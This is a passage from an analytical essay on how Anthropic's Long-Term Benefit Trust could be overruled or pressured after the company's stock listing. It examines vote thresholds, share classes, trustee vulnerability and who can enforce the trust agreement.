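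Some power to overrule the trust survives the listing. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. He expects the trust to take charge only after enough founders have left. The 85 percent figure predates the listing, so it may no longer apply. More importantly, Anthropic said in 2023 that stockholders in general held the override, whereas on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees now hold it together.

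### What an 85 percent vote would take

The old threshold of 75 percent still shows how much the founders' special share changes who can overrule the trust. An override that needs 85 percent of the votes fails if the holders of just over 15 percent withhold their support. Under the old threshold, opponents would have needed just over 25 percent, so the increase made the trust considerably safer.

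Amazon, Google and the public benefit fund hold Class N stock, which normally cannot vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6 percent of the company and Google's at 13.4 percent, and the fund holds 5 percent. Excluding these stakes, which total about a third of the company, raises the founders' share from a tenth of the company to about 15 percent of the voting shares. Their true share is probably a little higher, because other business partners also hold non-voting stock. These calculations are approximate because they mix figures from before and after the offering.

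The other uncertainty is whether the Class F share counts toward the voting power needed for an override. The share is left out when voting power is calculated for lawsuits to enforce the trust agreement, and an override could use the same method. The table shows both possibilities.

| If an override needs 85% | Class F left out | Class F counted |
|---|---|---|
| Holding needed to block it | Just over 15% of Class A | Just over 30% of Class A |
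| Founders' portion of the vote | About 15% | About 58% |
| Can the founders block it alone? | Borderline | Yes |
| Support the founders need from other Class A votes | About 82% | About 65% |

In the right-hand column, the founders have 50.1 percent from the special share and about 7.5 points from their own Class A stock. They would need another 27.4 points from the other holders, who have 42.4. If the founders gave away 80 percent of their stock and its votes, they could no longer come close to blocking an override under the first method, but they could still easily block one under the second.

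If Class F counts, outside investors can't overrule the trust unless the founders agree. The founders can't do it alone either, because investors with a little under a third of the Class A votes could stop them.

Shareholders who don't vote make an override even harder if the threshold applies to all votes that could be cast. In Disney's contested election in 2024, holders of about 68 percent of the shares voted. With the same turnout among Anthropic's Class A holders and every vote in favour, an override would get 68 percent without the founders' special share and 84 percent with it, one point short of the threshold. Turnout at Anthropic might well be higher, since employees and early investors own much of the stock and have strong opinions about the company. Still, any very high threshold is harder to reach once shares are spread among the public, as Air Products found at Airgas.

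### Where a campaign could press

Investors have no obvious way to vote out a trust-appointed director, so they would have to make that director want to leave. They could still use all the methods used elsewhere, including leaks, investigations, hostile labels and threats to sue. Driving a director out would gain them less because the trust can choose the replacement, but judging by the months without Kreps, even a temporary vacancy can matter.

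A trustee may be an easier target than a director. Each trustee's term ends within a year, so if the other trustees find a colleague's reputation embarrassing, they can choose somebody else without proving anything or removing anyone early. Trustees also have careers to protect. Shah runs a health charity that depends on governments and donors, and Fontaine's think tank works on questions that matter to Anthropic's customers and critics in government. Somebody who wanted to influence the trust could complain to a trustee's employer without contacting Anthropic.

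With four trustees in office, a majority is three. A campaign that persuaded one trustee to leave and two others to be more careful would make Anthropic's most powerful outside body reluctant to fight, without changing any rule in its agreement. Staggered three-year terms would make the trustees harder to wear down. Such terms would also keep a poor trustee in place for longer, so the company would need a good procedure for removing a trustee for cause.

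Opponents could also target the trust's terms. If Mowshowitz is right about who can overrule the trust, this is where the structure is most vulnerable to a repeat of 2023. Sam Altman and OpenAI's employees had no legal power over the directors, and they won by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, founders and employees acting together would have a legal way to get the same result without threatening to destroy the company.

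Some differences favour Anthropic. Its seven founders share one vote, whereas Altman and Brockman could act on their own. The founders also designed the trust, and someone who has promised to give away 80 percent of their fortune has less to gain from a hurried release. But the trust exists partly for cases where the founders are wrong, and most of the staff might side with the founders in those cases.

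Anthropic's financial commitments could put pressure on everyone at once. Its contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after 30 September 2026, probably nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Sharma suggests that an AI company should calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. If Anthropic's payments were spread evenly over the year, about $17 billion would come due during such a delay, whether or not the company had a new model to sell.

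Google had agreed to provide another $10 billion on certain conditions, and Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon and Google can't vote against a cautious director, but a supplier's contract can make the director's decision more expensive. Zinner adds that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them this way. The listing also helps, since Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from it and can afford a delay better than most companies.

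### Who can enforce the trust agreement

The Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their lawsuit because their agreement gave them no right to sue for the company. Anthropic's trust agreement is more careful about who can enforce it. Sharma lists four parties: the voting trustees, the company, the holder of the founders' share, and shareholders who together have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for at least a year. The shareholders must also stay above 10 percent throughout the case.

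Outsiders have almost no way to use the shareholder route. A third of the roughly 17 billion shares cannot vote, and 10 percent of the rest would be more than a billion shares, worth over $90 billion at the offer price of $83. Investors who first bought in the offering could not qualify before November 2027. Only a group of large early investors is likely to meet the test, and they may not want to strengthen the trust.

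Directors are not on the list, so if the founders tried to bypass the trust to remove a director, that director would have to rely on the trustees to sue. The trustees would probably have the standing and the motive, which puts the director in a better position than Anuradha Mittal was at Ben & Jerry's. But if the trustees were afraid to sue, the director could be left with no way to enforce the rules.

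### Whether an override is a weakness

Anthropic argues that it needed the override because nobody had tried this structure before and the first version was unlikely to be right. A trust that no one could change might end up run by people who were foolish, captured or absent, and the company would have no way to fix it. The company also wanted the arrangement to survive "end runs while the stakes are high", so it compromised on an override threshold that rose over time.

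Fried and Reiter also value the override because trustees who know that investors can end their power have a reason to avoid doing serious damage, even if that knowledge makes them weaker guardians.

Critics have long thought the override makes the trust too weak. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also complained that Anthropic had not published the details. On 22 October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, in Bilanz's German version, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still called the trust opaque and its rules undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement, so critics can now argue about its terms.

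Some critics judge Anthropic as a company, rather than the trust's rules or an individual director or trustee. In November 2026, for example, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Directors should expect to hear such criticism, and measures that protect them from reputational attack should not shield the company from it.

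The listing has weakened Fried and Reiter's case more than the critics'. Their argument depends on investors being able to step in when guardians go too far. If an override now requires the founders' support, outside investors have lost that protection, and the trustees have to worry mainly about the managers they supervise. A high threshold among investors with different interests would protect the trust from being overruled unless those investors very broadly lost confidence in it. An override power shared by founders and employees is more dangerous, because the two groups work together every day and are likely to want the same thing when a cautious board opposes them.

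An override could instead require a large majority of outside shareholders, excluding founders' and employees' votes, and take effect only after six months. Investors could still end an arrangement that had plainly failed, but management couldn't use the override to win an argument about a particular model, and the trustees would have time to explain themselves before anyone voted.
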